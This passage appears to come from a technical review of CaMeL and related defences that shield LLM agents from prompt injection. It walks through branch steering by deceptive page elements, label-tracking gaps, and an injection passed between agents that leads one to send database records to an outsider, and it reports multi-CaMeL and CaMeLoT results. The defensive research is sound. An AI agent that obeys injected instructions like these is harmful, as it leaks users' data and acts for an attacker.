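Planning ahead is much harder when the agent operates a screen. Foerster and colleagues' planner had to allow for pop-ups, failed clicks and programs that might already be open. Its average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for tasks with ordinary tools such as email and calendars. The resulting agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. That is a large loss, but still a surprisingly good result for an agent whose planner never sees the screen.

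### What CaMeL leaves open

An attacker can still influence which of the planned branches the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If the plan includes closing a pop-up, a deceptive page element may lead the agent to click on the attacker's advertisement instead. Control-flow integrity still holds because the click was in the plan. Foerster and colleagues tested cross-checks such as comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, but regard any such defence for screen-based agents as probabilistic.

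Label tracking also has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues relay a criticism from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable keeps its trusted label even though its value depends on the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that strong guarantees about information flow are difficult in Python, because features such as exceptions can redirect a program in ways that are hard to analyse in advance.

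*The LLMbda Calculus* proposes a stricter standard, a form of noninterference. Roughly, changing the untrusted input must not change the probabilities of anything an observer can see, except by preventing the program from finishing. This would rule out branch steering. But an agent that met the standard for every tool output and every visible action would be close to the blind controller that ignores its reports, so it would be of little use for handling email.

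CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator asked one agent for records from a database, summarised them and told another agent to send the summary to a colleague. An injected instruction in the database reached the second agent as part of the coordinator's message. Each agent followed its own plan correctly, but the second agent's planner had treated the message as its user's request and added a step that sent the data to an outsider.

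Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits messages between agents into two parts. One is the instruction, which may not depend on any tool output. The other is labelled data, which contains everything that does depend on tool output and which the receiving planner can't read. On 949 injection attempts per model, the average success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed, so the 0% result is weaker evidence than the argument from the design. That argument assumes the labels are correct, and multi-CaMeL inherits the gap in CaMeL's tracking. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

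### Which proofs become easier

CaMeLoT, an extension built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the planner's program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, which examines every path through those states, to test rules such as "never isolate a computer from the network before requesting approval". It allows each loop to repeat any number of times. This simplification can make it reject a safe plan, but doesn't hide violations. When a plan fails, the planner receives the offending path and tries again. CaMeLoT could check 22 of 28 security policies written for CaMeL. The others depended on facts available only at run time, such as who can currently read a file.

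The proof is easier for rules of this kind than for a congestion controller. The designer can be sure that the admissible set is complete by admitting every possible text, but must still justify what counts as trusted. If an attacker can edit a tool's description, or the user pastes a stranger's email into the request, the planner will read the attacker's words. The second half of the proof requires checking only a short program, so the planner can be as large as its developer likes. By contrast, Eliyahu and colleagues' solver needed hours to check eight steps of Aurora, which has 48 neurons.

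Unsafe outcomes are easier to specify for the congestion controller than for a language-model agent, since a buffer overflow is easy to express in numbers. No formula yet defines a faithful summary of an email or a harmful click on an unfamiliar page. Even the approval rule does not require the agent to check whether approval was granted. The plan that Nikolaou and colleagues use as their safe example satisfies the rule, although the agent requests approval and then isolates the computer without checking the answer. Whether anyone has to agree first depends on how the approval tool works.

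CaMeLoT also tries to extract requirements from the user's request, such as "eventually call this tool" or "cause no side effects except these". These requirements cover part of what the user wants, but only if the user knows which actions the task needs. A user who asks an agent to handle the requests in an email lets the email's author choose the actions, and a planner that isn't allowed to read the email can't write the program.
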